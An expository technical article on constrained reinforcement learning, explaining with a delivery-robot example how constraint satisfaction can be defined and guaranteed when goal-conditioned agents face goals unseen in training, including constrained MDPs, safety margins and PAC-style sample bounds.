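# Generalization guarantees for constraint satisfaction in goal-conditioned agents

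## Constrained decision problems, goals and contexts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured cost, such as collisions or unauthorized use of resources, below a set limit. Many such agents also take a goal as an input, so that one trained system can handle a range of requests, which is too large to cover fully in training. A generalization guarantee for such an agent is a proof, under stated assumptions, that it will stay within the limit on goals and tasks absent from training.

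A delivery robot, for example, leaves a depot, drives through a town to whatever address it receives, and earns reward for delivering. Its operator tolerates only a small number of collisions per trip. The robot practised on a few hundred of the town's forty thousand addresses.

### The constrained MDP

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the robot is in a state s (its position, its speed, whatever stands nearby) and takes an action a, for instance a steering command. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A starting distribution gives the odds of beginning in each state. A policy π(a | s) is the robot's rule of behaviour: it assigns a probability to each action in each state.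 Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on arrive step by step, and the expected return of a policy is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E averages over the randomness in starts, transitions and actions. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

A constrained MDP has a second stream of numbers, the costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. For the robot, the cost is 1 at every collision and 0 otherwise. Expected cost C(π) is the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards. The problem, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, is then

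maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. A constrained MDP may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how things work. Whether a learned policy must satisfy the inequality exactly (strict feasibility) or may overshoot by a small tolerance (relaxed feasibility) is a separate choice.

The budget limits an average, so a robot with a budget of 0.2 collisions per trip may still collide three times on one trip if enough other trips are collision-free. Discounting also applies to costs, so at γ = 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision against the budget. Some experimental work avoids this by adding up undiscounted costs over an episode. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, discount the reward but define the budget as the largest allowable sum of costs in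 an episode. A budget of 25 therefore sets a different limit depending on whether costs are discounted.

Some papers also state the constraint as a lower bound on a utility instead of an upper bound on a cost. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, start from a utility whose expected discounted sum must be at least some threshold b. They then subtract (1 − γ)b from the utility at every step. The discounted subtractions add up to b, so the requirement becomes "value at least zero". Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, write it that way from the start, and use the letter c for a quantity that should be high. From here on, cost is always something to keep low, and the constraint is C(π) ≤ d. The "value" that must be at least zero in those papers corresponds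 to d − C(π), the unused part of the budget.

### The feasible set and the safety margin

A policy is feasible if it stays within the budget, and the feasible set contains all such policies. Suppose the robot has three options for a certain address, with no discounting. A narrow alley is fast and gives a reward of 10, with 0.5 expected collisions. The boulevard gives a reward of 6, with 0.1 expected collisions. Staying parked outside the depot gives no reward and still has 0.05 expected collisions, because cyclists can hit the parked robot. With a budget of 0.2, the alley is infeasible and the other two options are feasible. Any mixture of the three that averages 0.2 expected collisions or fewer is also feasible.

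The safety margin, technically called the Slater constant, is the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Here it is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) describes it as a measure of the size of the feasible region that determines how difficult the problem is. If the operator lowers the budget to 0.1, the margin falls to 0.05. At a budget of 0.04, no policy is feasible because even a parked robot exceeds the budget.

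The margin does not depend on reward, so one can find it by solving an ordinary MDP in which the robot's only objective is to avoid collisions.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

If the robot must always take the same route, the best feasible choice is the boulevard, which earns a reward of 6 and uses only half the collision budget. If it instead chooses at random on each trip, taking the alley with probability 0.25 and the boulevard otherwise, its expected collisions are 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly the budget, and its expected reward rises to 7.

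An ordinary MDP never requires this. With finitely many states and actions, it always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state, and that policy is optimal from every starting state at once. Constrained MDPs lose both properties. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog essay on how the two models differ, has a small example with two states, left and right. In cost terms it runs as follows. From the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing and costs nothing, or move right, which earns 1 and costs 1. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 and has a cost of −1, a credit. The budget is zero and only the first step counts (γ = 0). Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability that the policy stays there. The constraint is

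β(1 − p) − (1 − β) ≤ 0, which means p ≥ (2β − 1)/β

whenever β is above one half. Since moving right earns more, the best policy uses the smallest p allowed. For β = 0.6 that is 1/3, and for β = 0.8 it is 3/4. At β = 0.5 or below, the agent can always move right. Its behaviour in the left state has to change because of how often it starts somewhere else.

This is because the budget covers an average over starts, so safe starts offset risky ones. If half the robot's trips begin at a quiet suburban depot, their low collision rate leaves room in the budget for more collisions on trips that begin in the crowded centre. If the operator later moves more of the work to the central depot, the same policy can go over budget even though the streets haven't changed.

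Randomness has practical drawbacks too. The essay points out that it is hard to defend a system that rolls dice, because people want to know why the car turned left. But insisting on a deterministic policy can be expensive. In the worst case the loss is as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy, and merely checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in general. (With randomized policies and a single constraint, the check is as easy as solving an ordinary MDP.)

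Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty per collision does not pick out the right policy, even when the penalty is the right size. At a penalty of 10, the alley nets 10 − 5 = 5 and the boulevard 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot has no preference, and taking the alley every time scores the same as taking it one time in four. At any lower penalty the robot always prefers the alley, and at any higher penalty it never takes it. Treating the penalty as a substitute for the constraint is usually called the scalarization fallacy, the name Ding and colleagues use.

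Penalties are still useful. Lagrangian methods weight the cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which they adjust during training until the policy meets the budget. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses in advance how much to subtract from the reward for violations. A shield instead checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe before the robot executes them.

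### Goals and contexts

So far the robot has had only one address to reach. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes the goal g as an input, so one trained policy can serve every address. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also uses the name "universal policy" for such a policy. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

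Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, combine this with a budget and call the result a constrained goal-augmented MDP. The reward r(s, a, g) depends on the goal and is 1 if the agent ends up close enough to g. The cost c(s, a) does not depend on the goal, so a collision has the same cost wherever the robot was heading. Expected cost still varies from goal to goal because the policy behaves differently for each one. The objective averages reward over a distribution of goals, but the formula for the constraint doesn't include this distribution, so it is unclear whether the budget applies to every goal separately or only to the average.

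The terminology is not settled. Gorbov and colleagues call much the same thing a constrained goal-conditioned MDP, but Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, use that term for a problem with no cost budget. Their constraints, such as "no two objects overlap", restrict which states can serve as starts and goals during training.

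*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that cost functions and budgets belong to particular tasks, so they do not carry over to a setting where every goal is in effect its own task. With collisions, this objection seems weak for the cost function, which all goals can share. It seems stronger for the budget, because a limit of 0.2 collisions may be generous for a trip across the street and very tight for one across town.

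A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs indexed by a context, which stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, motivated by website visitors whose responses depend on characteristics the site may not know, such as age or location. All members of the family share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting distribution can depend on the context. Goals, friction and street plans can all be contexts. The literature uses "CMDP" for both contextual and constrained MDPs, so it helps to spell out both names.

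Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use contextual MDPs to define a test of generalization. An agent trains on a set of training contexts, and its expected return is then measured on a set of testing contexts with no further training (hence "zero-shot"). In Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels, the usual protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range. The definition includes return but no cost function, so a constraint has to be added. They also think it is almost certainly impossible to prove anything about learning performance from the contextual structure alone, since one can easily invent families of tasks in which the training contexts give no information about the others. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about how the tasks differ.

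### What can change between tasks

Four kinds of change matter for a constraint, and they affect the feasible set differently. The last column of the table covers ordinary policies π(a | s), which do not take the goal as input.

| What changes | For the delivery robot | Which policies are feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a new address | the same ones, if the address affects only the reward |
| Layout | another district, a building site, a different depot | can change, because starts, transitions or the places where collisions happen differ |
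| Dynamics | ice on the road, a heavier parcel | can change, because the same action leads somewhere else |
| The constraint | a street newly off limits, a lower collision budget | can change, because the rule itself differs |

A goal-conditioned policy can be unsafe on a new goal even when the goal changes only the reward. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) note in *Contextualize Me* that goals typically change the reward and leave the dynamics alone. Feasibility does not depend on reward, so in that case the feasible set and the safety margin of 0.15 are the same for every address in town. But given an address it never trained on, the policy may behave in ways it never has before, and safe behaviour at the other addresses does not by itself guarantee that the new behaviour stays inside the feasible set.

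A new goal can also make the collision budget much harder to stay within. If the only route to some address carries 0.3 expected collisions per trip, the robot can keep its average within the budget of 0.2 only by staying parked on at least a third of the trips.

The mild case also requires that the goal not affect when the episode ends. If the episode ends on delivery, a distant address means more time on the road and more chances to hit something, so the goal affects the cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for this kind of dependence by including the goal in the transition probabilities.

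Real deployments mix these kinds of variation. In Kirk and colleagues' self-driving example, the journey determines the reward, the location determines the starting distribution, and the road surface determines the transitions. Weather and lighting change only the camera images. They leave the true feasible set unchanged, but a vehicle whose policy relies on those images may still misjudge where it is. Dynamics are also difficult because the robot may be unable to observe them. It can read the address on the parcel, but it may discover the ice only by sliding on it. Friction also varies continuously, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out, so the family of tasks is uncountable and no training run can cover every task.

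Success is harder to measure when the constraint changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that moved the costly regions of a map between phases of training and tracked how often the agent reached its goal safely. In one arrangement, the only feasible routes were a single line at the top and another at the bottom. If the costly region had blocked the whole path, no agent could have achieved a rate above zero, so the rates from different phases are not directly comparable. The budget can also vary. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each task as a constrained MDP whose definition includes a budget, and studies whether an agent can improve on unseen tasks while staying within that budget.

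Ni and Kamgarpour let everything vary at once except the states, the actions and the discount factor. This calls for two versions of the safety margin. The weaker version requires each task to have a policy, possibly a different one for each task, that stays within the budget with room to spare. The stronger version requires a single policy that does so on every task. The delivery robot satisfies the stronger version as long as parking is safe everywhere. A vehicle that has to keep moving may not. If traffic keeps left in one country and right in another, each country has a safe way to drive, but no single policy is safe in both unless the vehicle can tell which country it is in.

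## What it means for a constraint to hold on a new goal

A claim that the delivery robot stays within its budget on new addresses can mean at least four things, and a policy may satisfy some of them and fail others. Suppose a trip has a cost of 1 if the robot hits anything on the way and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected cost of policy π for goal g, written C(π, g), is then the violation rate for g, meaning the share of trips to g that involve a collision. The budget d is 0.10, G is the family of all goals the robot may receive, and a distribution over G gives the probability of each.

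### Four readings

| The constraint holds | Formula | Two goals, rates 0.02 and 0.18 | 1,000 goals, 10 always in violation | Every goal at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on average over goals | E_g[C(π, g)] ≤ d | passes | passes | passes |
| on each goal, for all but a share ε of goals | P_g[C(π, g) ≤ d] ≥ 1 − ε | fails unless ε ≥ 0.5 | passes if ε ≥ 0.01 | passes |
| on every goal in the family | C(π, g) ≤ d for all g in G | fails | fails | passes |
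| at every time step | no collision at any step, with probability 1, for all g in G | fails | fails | fails |

The goals within each example are equally likely. With two goals, the average violation rate is exactly 0.10, so the policy meets the budget even though nearly one in five trips to the second address has a collision. With 1,000 goals, every trip to ten of the addresses has a collision and trips to the other 990 never do, so the average is 0.01, a tenth of the budget.

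*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) draws the same distinction for contextual bandits, a simpler problem in which the learner makes one choice per round after seeing the context. The paper notes that under an average budget, even the best policy may exceed the limit in some contexts if it stays below it in others. Training with one Lagrange multiplier for all goals tends to produce similar unevenness across goals, because the multiplier responds only to the average.

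Averages are even less informative when there are several constraints. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that every constraint can hold on average even if no part of the input space satisfies them all. If half the addresses have a collision rate of 0.18 and a noise-complaint rate of 0.02, and the other half have the reverse, both averages are 0.10 but no address meets both limits.

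Meeting the budget on every goal guarantees the average and the "all but a share" readings, but neither of those two guarantees the other. If the 990 good goals in the earlier example of 1,000 each have a rate of exactly 0.10, the policy meets the budget on 99% of goals, but its average is 0.109, which is over budget. A policy can also meet the budget on average while breaking it on 99 goals out of 100, if its rate is 0.101 on each of those 99 and 0.001 on the other.

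Measuring only the excess over budget also helps. Pandit and colleagues sum the positive part of each round's cost minus the budget, so that rounds under budget cannot offset rounds over it. If a policy is alternately 0.02 over budget and 0.02 under it, the ordinary sum over 1,000 rounds never rises above 0.02, while the positive parts add up to 10. The researchers tested an algorithm designed to control this stricter measure by having it choose among ready-made controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. Its violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of methods whose weight on the cost depends on past surpluses and deficits. For the two goals above, the average excess measured this way is 0.04.

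A learner can satisfy a constraint on all but a tiny share of goals and still be far from a choice that satisfies it on every goal. Boero and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing the largest number θ that satisfies θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, because x can come arbitrarily close to 0, but a learner that has seen N values will choose the smallest of them. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/N if x is uniform, only as 1/log N if values near 0 are rare enough, and even more slowly for some other distributions. Yet for any continuous distribution, the chance that a new x falls below the smallest of N observed values is about 1/N, so the learner's θ soon satisfies the constraint on nearly all values, even if it is still far from 0.

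### Safety within a single trip

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the strict time-step constraint as

P[c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every step t

where ξ is the highest cost allowed at any one step. For collisions ξ is 0. The limit can also vary from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. A weaker version bounds only the expected cost at each step, which lets the robot exceed the limit on some trips if it stays low enough at the same step on others.

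Many authors take a middle course and bound the probability that a trip contains any violation. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays in the safe set for the entire trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. The collision cost used here has this form because it is incurred at most once per trip. By contrast, a limit on the number of unsafe steps can allow violations on every trajectory, as long as there are few enough of them. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly notes that safety averaged over time steps is necessary but not sufficient for a safe trajectory. If every 100-step trip contains exactly one unsafe step, 99% of steps are safe, but no trip is safe throughout.

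A budget on unsafe steps can still guarantee safe trips if it is small enough. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expectation at or below δ therefore makes the policy (1 − δ)-safe, but it also rules out some acceptable policies. Suppose 1% of trips go wrong and each of those has 20 unsafe steps. The expected number is then 0.2, which exceeds a budget of 0.10 even though 99% of trips are entirely safe.

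### Relaxed and strict feasibility

To state relaxed and strict feasibility exactly, let J* be the highest reward any feasible policy can earn, and τ a small tolerance. In the definitions of Vaswani and colleagues, restated for costs, a learned policy has to satisfy

- relaxed feasibility: J(π) ≥ J* − τ and C(π) ≤ d + τ
- strict feasibility: J(π) ≥ J* − τ and C(π) ≤ d

Relaxed and strict feasibility allow the same shortfall in reward, but they treat cost differently. With a budget of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.01, a violation rate of 0.105 is acceptable under relaxed feasibility but not under strict feasibility. The tolerances for reward and cost need not be equal. Ni and Kamgarpour define a stricter condition, calling a policy ξ-feasible if its cost is at least ξ below the limit, which here means C(π) ≤ d − ξ.

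The tolerance τ limits the size of a violation, whereas ε limits the share of goals that have one. A guarantee may use both:

P_g[C(π, g) ≤ d + τ] ≥ 1 − ε

A guarantee usually includes a third small number, the probability that the training sample was unrepresentative and the guarantee fails altogether. A statement such as "safe with 99% probability" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 1% refers to trips, goals or training runs.

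Even a strictly feasible policy may meet its budget only as an average over several policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies both standards to agents that learn by acting, and its proof for the relaxed case concerns a mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the policies tried during learning and follows it. The expected cost of a mixture is the average of its components' expected costs, so an equal mixture of two policies with violation rates of 0.02 and 0.18 meets a budget of 0.10, although the second policy exceeds it.

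### Which new goals, and how much adaptation

Kirk and colleagues distinguish between testing on new contexts drawn from the training distribution and testing on contexts outside it. If the operator picked the robot's few hundred training addresses at random from the town's forty thousand, another address picked the same way is new but comes from the same distribution. An address on an industrial estate in another town is outside that distribution.

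The average and the "all but a share" readings depend on how often each goal occurs, just as the robot's average cost depended on how often it started from each depot. If trips to the address with a violation rate of 0.18 go from half of all trips to three quarters, the average violation rate rises from 0.10 to 0.14. A constraint that holds on every goal in G still holds when these frequencies change, but it may not hold on goals outside G.

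Robust reinforcement learning offers a requirement between meeting the budget on average and meeting it on every goal. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) contrast methods that prepare for the worst environment in a set with methods that prepare for the worst distribution over environments, which are usually less conservative. If the operator knows only that the harder address will make up between 40% and 60% of trips, the worst average is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.116. The set of distributions determines how strict the requirement is. If the set allows all trips to go to any one address, the requirement is the same as meeting the budget on every goal.

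How much the agent may learn after it receives the new goal also matters. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot use rules out even collecting data from the test tasks beforehand. The policy may still use what has happened so far in the current episode, so a robot that slows down after its wheels slip still counts. They add a practical argument for zero-shot use in high-stakes settings: verification takes substantial resources, and every later update to the policy would probably require repeating it.

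*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* studies a case between zero-shot use and retraining. The policy's parameters stay fixed, but its input includes the transitions and costs of earlier episodes on the same task, so its behaviour can improve as episodes accumulate.

If the agent adapts to the new task, a guarantee must also specify which policies the constraint covers. Safe exploration, as Ni and Kamgarpour define it, requires every policy the agent tries while learning the new task to be feasible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that poor reward is tolerable during learning but safety must hold throughout. Other guarantees are weaker. Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound constraint violation averaged over tasks, so the violation on a single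 task can still be large. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires the adapted policy to be safe at every state it visits.

### The reward gap and the constraint gap

Two differences summarize how a policy changes between training and test:

reward gap = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

constraint gap = C_test(π) − C_train(π)

Kirk and colleagues define the reward gap as training reward minus test reward. The constraint gap is test cost minus training cost, because cost should be low, so a positive gap means the policy does worse at test in both cases. The policy stays within the budget at test exactly when the constraint gap is no larger than d − C_train(π), the budget left unused in training. With a gap of 0.03, a policy with a violation rate of 0.05 in training still satisfies the constraint, but one with a rate of 0.08 violates it.

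In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured such gaps for eight algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others, so the context was a patient's physiology, not a goal. They judged the policies by time in range, the percentage of time blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and by a risk index that rises with dangerous glucose levels. Both measures track the training reward and cost but are not identical to them. The limits were more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5.

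Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patients and broke both on the new ones. With Constrained Policy Optimization, average time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7% and the risk index rose from 4.09 to 5.72. This constraint gap of about 1.6 exceeded the policy's 0.91 margin on the training patients.

The eighth algorithm, Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization, had almost no gap, and its risk index improved slightly, from 20.34 to 19.97. But 19.97 is about four times the limit, and time in range was below 40% for both groups. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that acts at random will probably have a reward gap of zero. The same is true of cost, and a robot that never leaves the depot would also have a very small constraint gap. The gaps therefore need to appear next to the test reward and test cost.

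### The threshold argument

Suppose the robot has a violation rate of 0.095 in training, just inside its budget of 0.10, and earns an average reward of 6. On new goals, its reward falls by 1%, to 5.94, and its violation rate rises by 0.01, to 0.105. Few people would say its ability to deliver had failed to generalize, but it no longer satisfies the constraint. According to the threshold argument, constraint satisfaction is more fragile than reward, even when the underlying errors are equally small.

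Optimization makes this worse because a policy that maximizes reward will often use the entire budget, as the robot did when it took the alley on one trip in four. Any increase in cost is then a violation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* avoids the problem in its analysis by assuming that the optimal policy lies strictly inside the limit, though possibly by a very small amount.

The size of a violation is just as continuous as reward. J(π) and C(π) are the same kind of sum, so with bounded rewards and costs, a proof that a small change in the task has little effect on one can usually be adapted to the other. The two differ here because the constraint is judged as pass or fail and reward is not. If the operator required an average reward of at least 5.95, the fall to 5.94 would be a failure too. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constraint would pass at 0.105.

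This reply seems right about budgets on expected cost. The difference between 0.095 and 0.105 is one extra trip with a collision in every hundred, and nothing changes abruptly at 0.10. The reply is much less convincing when a single event causes the damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and that a smooth penalty may be unable to represent it. In that case, the outcome itself has a threshold. A reward criterion could also have one, for example if delivering a medicine late were fatal, so even this is not a general difference between rewards and costs.

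An operator who needs strict feasibility can train to a tighter budget, and how much reward this loses depends on the safety margin. For the earlier robot, which chooses among the alley, the boulevard and parking, tightening a budget of 0.2 expected collisions by 0.01 reduces the best reward from 7 to 6.9. At a budget of 0.10, where the margin is a third as large, the same tightening forces the robot to stay parked on a fifth of its trips and reduces the best reward from 6 to 4.8.

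### Which reading suits which use

A limit on machine wear usually only needs to hold on average over goals, provided the goals are weighted by how often they occur in actual use. Wear accumulates across jobs, so a gearbox that loses 0.02 units on one job and 0.18 on the next ends up in the same state as one that loses 0.10 on both. A limit on stored energy has to hold on each trip. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car whose total consumption before it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds. Charge left over on one trip does not help a car stranded on another.

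Collisions need a budget for each goal, since safe streets elsewhere don't protect people on a dangerous one. With forty thousand addresses, it may only be possible to show that all but a small share meet the budget. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), for instance, uses sampled scenarios to bound the probability of a violation. But ε = 0.01 would still allow the ten addresses with a collision on every trip, so it would be sensible to add a looser limit that applies to every goal. Collisions that could kill someone belong under the time-step constraint.

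Authorization rules, such as a ban on opening certain files or entering certain buildings, need the time-step reading with a limit of zero. A violation rate of 0.10 would mean a breach on one task in ten, and relaxed feasibility would allow a few more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest achievable cost, which is commonly zero. The safety margin is then zero by definition, so theorems that assume a positive margin do not apply directly. The rule may also depend on the context. In the survey's example, the safe distance between merging cars grows in bad weather and at higher speeds. Permission to open a file can similarly depend on who requested the task, and the cost function then also needs the goal as an input.

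## What a sample of training goals can guarantee

If new goals come from the same distribution as the training goals, there is a good case that constraint satisfaction generalizes as well as reward does. The standard argument that a sample average is close to the true average applies to any bounded quantity, so it covers both.

### A bound for a finite list of policies

Suppose the operator draws n training addresses independently from the distribution of future requests and has M candidate policies. Each policy makes one trip to each address. The operator records whether the robot collided (1 or 0) and how much reward it earned, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write Ĉ(π) for a policy's collision rate on the training addresses and C(π) for its rate over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

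P(|Ĉ(π) − C(π)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

and the same inequality holds for average reward.

This covers a policy chosen before the trips. The operator will choose afterwards, however, and a long list probably contains a policy that was merely lucky on these addresses. So all 2M averages have to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 4M exp(−2nε²). Keeping that sum at or below δ requires

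n ≥ ln(4M/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the operator needs 2,258 addresses. If the operator checked only reward, there would be 1,000 averages to check instead of 2,000, and 2,120 addresses would be enough. Adding the constraint raises the number of addresses needed by less than 7%.

The guarantee is equally weak for both quantities when data are scarce. With 300 training addresses, ε is 0.137, which is more than the collision budget of 0.10. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires 56,449 draws, which is more than the number of addresses in the town.

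The operator then picks the policy with the highest training reward among those whose training collision rate is at most d + ε. If every average is accurate to within ε, the best truly feasible policy passes this test, so the chosen policy did at least as well in training. It follows that

J(π) ≥ J* − 2ε and C(π) ≤ d + 2ε

which is relaxed feasibility with a tolerance of 2ε. For strict feasibility the operator would have to accept only training rates of d − ε or less. That may exclude the best policies, and it is where exact constraint satisfaction starts to cost more data.

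The argument so far concerns the average over goals. It also covers the "all but a share" reading if the operator records, for each address, whether the policy's violation rate there exceeds the budget. Checking this takes many trips per address or a good simulator.

### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

Most useful classes of policies are infinite, so they need a measure of size other than ln M. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) addresses this for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels. It starts from the classical definition of a probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable class of models. A class is PAC learnable if, for any ε and δ, some finite number of samples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class, whatever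 distribution the samples come from.

Probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning asks for more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model must satisfy three conditions:

- its expected loss is at most ε above the lowest that any feasible model achieves;
- it exceeds the limit of each average constraint by at most ε;
- it satisfies each pointwise constraint, meaning one that applies to every single example, except on a set of examples with probability at most ε.

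The first two together amount to relaxed feasibility, and the third is the "all but a share" reading.

Chamon and Ribeiro's main theorem is that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. The number of samples needed is a constant times

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where V is the VC dimension of the class, roughly the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible combination. The expression is the same as for learning without constraints.

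One direction of the proof is immediate, since PACC learning includes ordinary learning as a special case. For the other, a finite VC dimension makes sample averages close to true averages for all models in the class at once (uniform convergence), as the sum over M policies did above. A model that meets an average constraint on the sample therefore meets it on the true average to within ε. For a pointwise constraint, the proof averages an indicator that is 1 when an example satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The indicator is 1 on every training example, so its true average is at least 1 − ε. With several constraints, the chances of failure add up, but the required sample size depends only logarithmically on δ, so offsetting this takes few extra samples.

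The theorem's learning rule picks the lowest-loss model among those that satisfy the constraints on the sample. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule can fail, using an example with only two candidate models. The better candidate meets two constraints exactly at their limits. Sampling noise pushes the two constraints in opposite directions, so the better candidate appears to violate one of them on practically every sample. The rule then picks the other candidate, whose loss is twice as high, and more data doesn't correct the mistake.

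Loosening the limits slightly during training, as in the finite-list bound above, makes the better candidate eligible again. Chamon and colleagues suggest this remedy but are not satisfied with it, because the right amount of loosening is hard to estimate and a looser limit can admit models that score better than any model meeting the original limits.

They prefer to learn with Lagrange multipliers. Chamon and Ribeiro had already analysed such a method for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. The 2021 paper extends the analysis to many non-convex losses. It assumes uniform convergence, losses that change gradually with the model's output, a model class that can closely approximate any average of its members, and at least one model that satisfies the constraints by a margin. For non-convex losses, it also requires some technical conditions on the data.

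The learned model then exceeds each limit by no more than an estimation error that shrinks like 1/√N for N samples. The error in the estimated optimal loss also depends on how rich the class is, and it grows with the multipliers, which are large when a constraint is hard to satisfy. A demanding constraint therefore makes this estimate less accurate but does not increase the bound on the violation. The theorem shows only that some minimizer of the weighted loss has these properties, and training may find a different one. It also requires costs that change gradually, so a robot's designer would need a smoother substitute for a collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1.

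Chamon and Ribeiro also tested their method on a small neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, the network changed its prediction for about 8% of the test set when the researchers reversed the recorded gender. With a pointwise constraint against such changes, its prediction stayed the same for over 99% of the test set. That is a good result for a fairness requirement, but a guarantee of this form is too weak for a ban on opening certain files, because more data can shrink ε but never bring it to zero.

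### Constraints on every goal

Boero and colleagues study pointwise constraints under a stricter definition of success, in which the learned objective must be neither much worse nor much better than the true optimum. Uniform convergence ensures that the learner satisfies the constraint on all but a small share of cases and does not score much worse than the optimum. But the learner may score much better, because it only has to satisfy the constraint on cases it has seen. This is why the learner in their example can approach the correct answer as slowly as 1/log N.

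Their explanation uses a separate Lagrange multiplier for every case z. At the optimum,

λ*(z) = (influence of the constraint at z on the optimum) / (probability of z)

Suppose one address in forty thousand lies behind a level crossing, and a policy that is safe there has to drive slowly everywhere. The constraint at that address has a large influence but the address has a tiny probability, so the multiplier is huge, and a sample of a few hundred addresses will almost certainly miss it. If no multiplier exceeds γ, the error in the optimal value of the multiplier problem is at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the ordinary estimation errors for the objective and the constraint.

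When the multipliers are not bounded, a designer can cap them at γ during training. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit. A low cap improves the statistical guarantee but reduces the penalty for violations.

They tested the approach on a classifier that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will solve a coding problem. The problems came from MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, capped pointwise training improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and reduced it on MBPP by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, apparently mostly because the classifier became less confident about answers it still got right. The analogous benefit for goals would be fewer violations at rarely requested addresses, but this experiment involved no policy or trips.

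### From examples to trips

The steps of a robot's trip are not independent samples, because each turn the robot takes determines what it meets afterwards, whereas a classifier has no influence on which example comes next.

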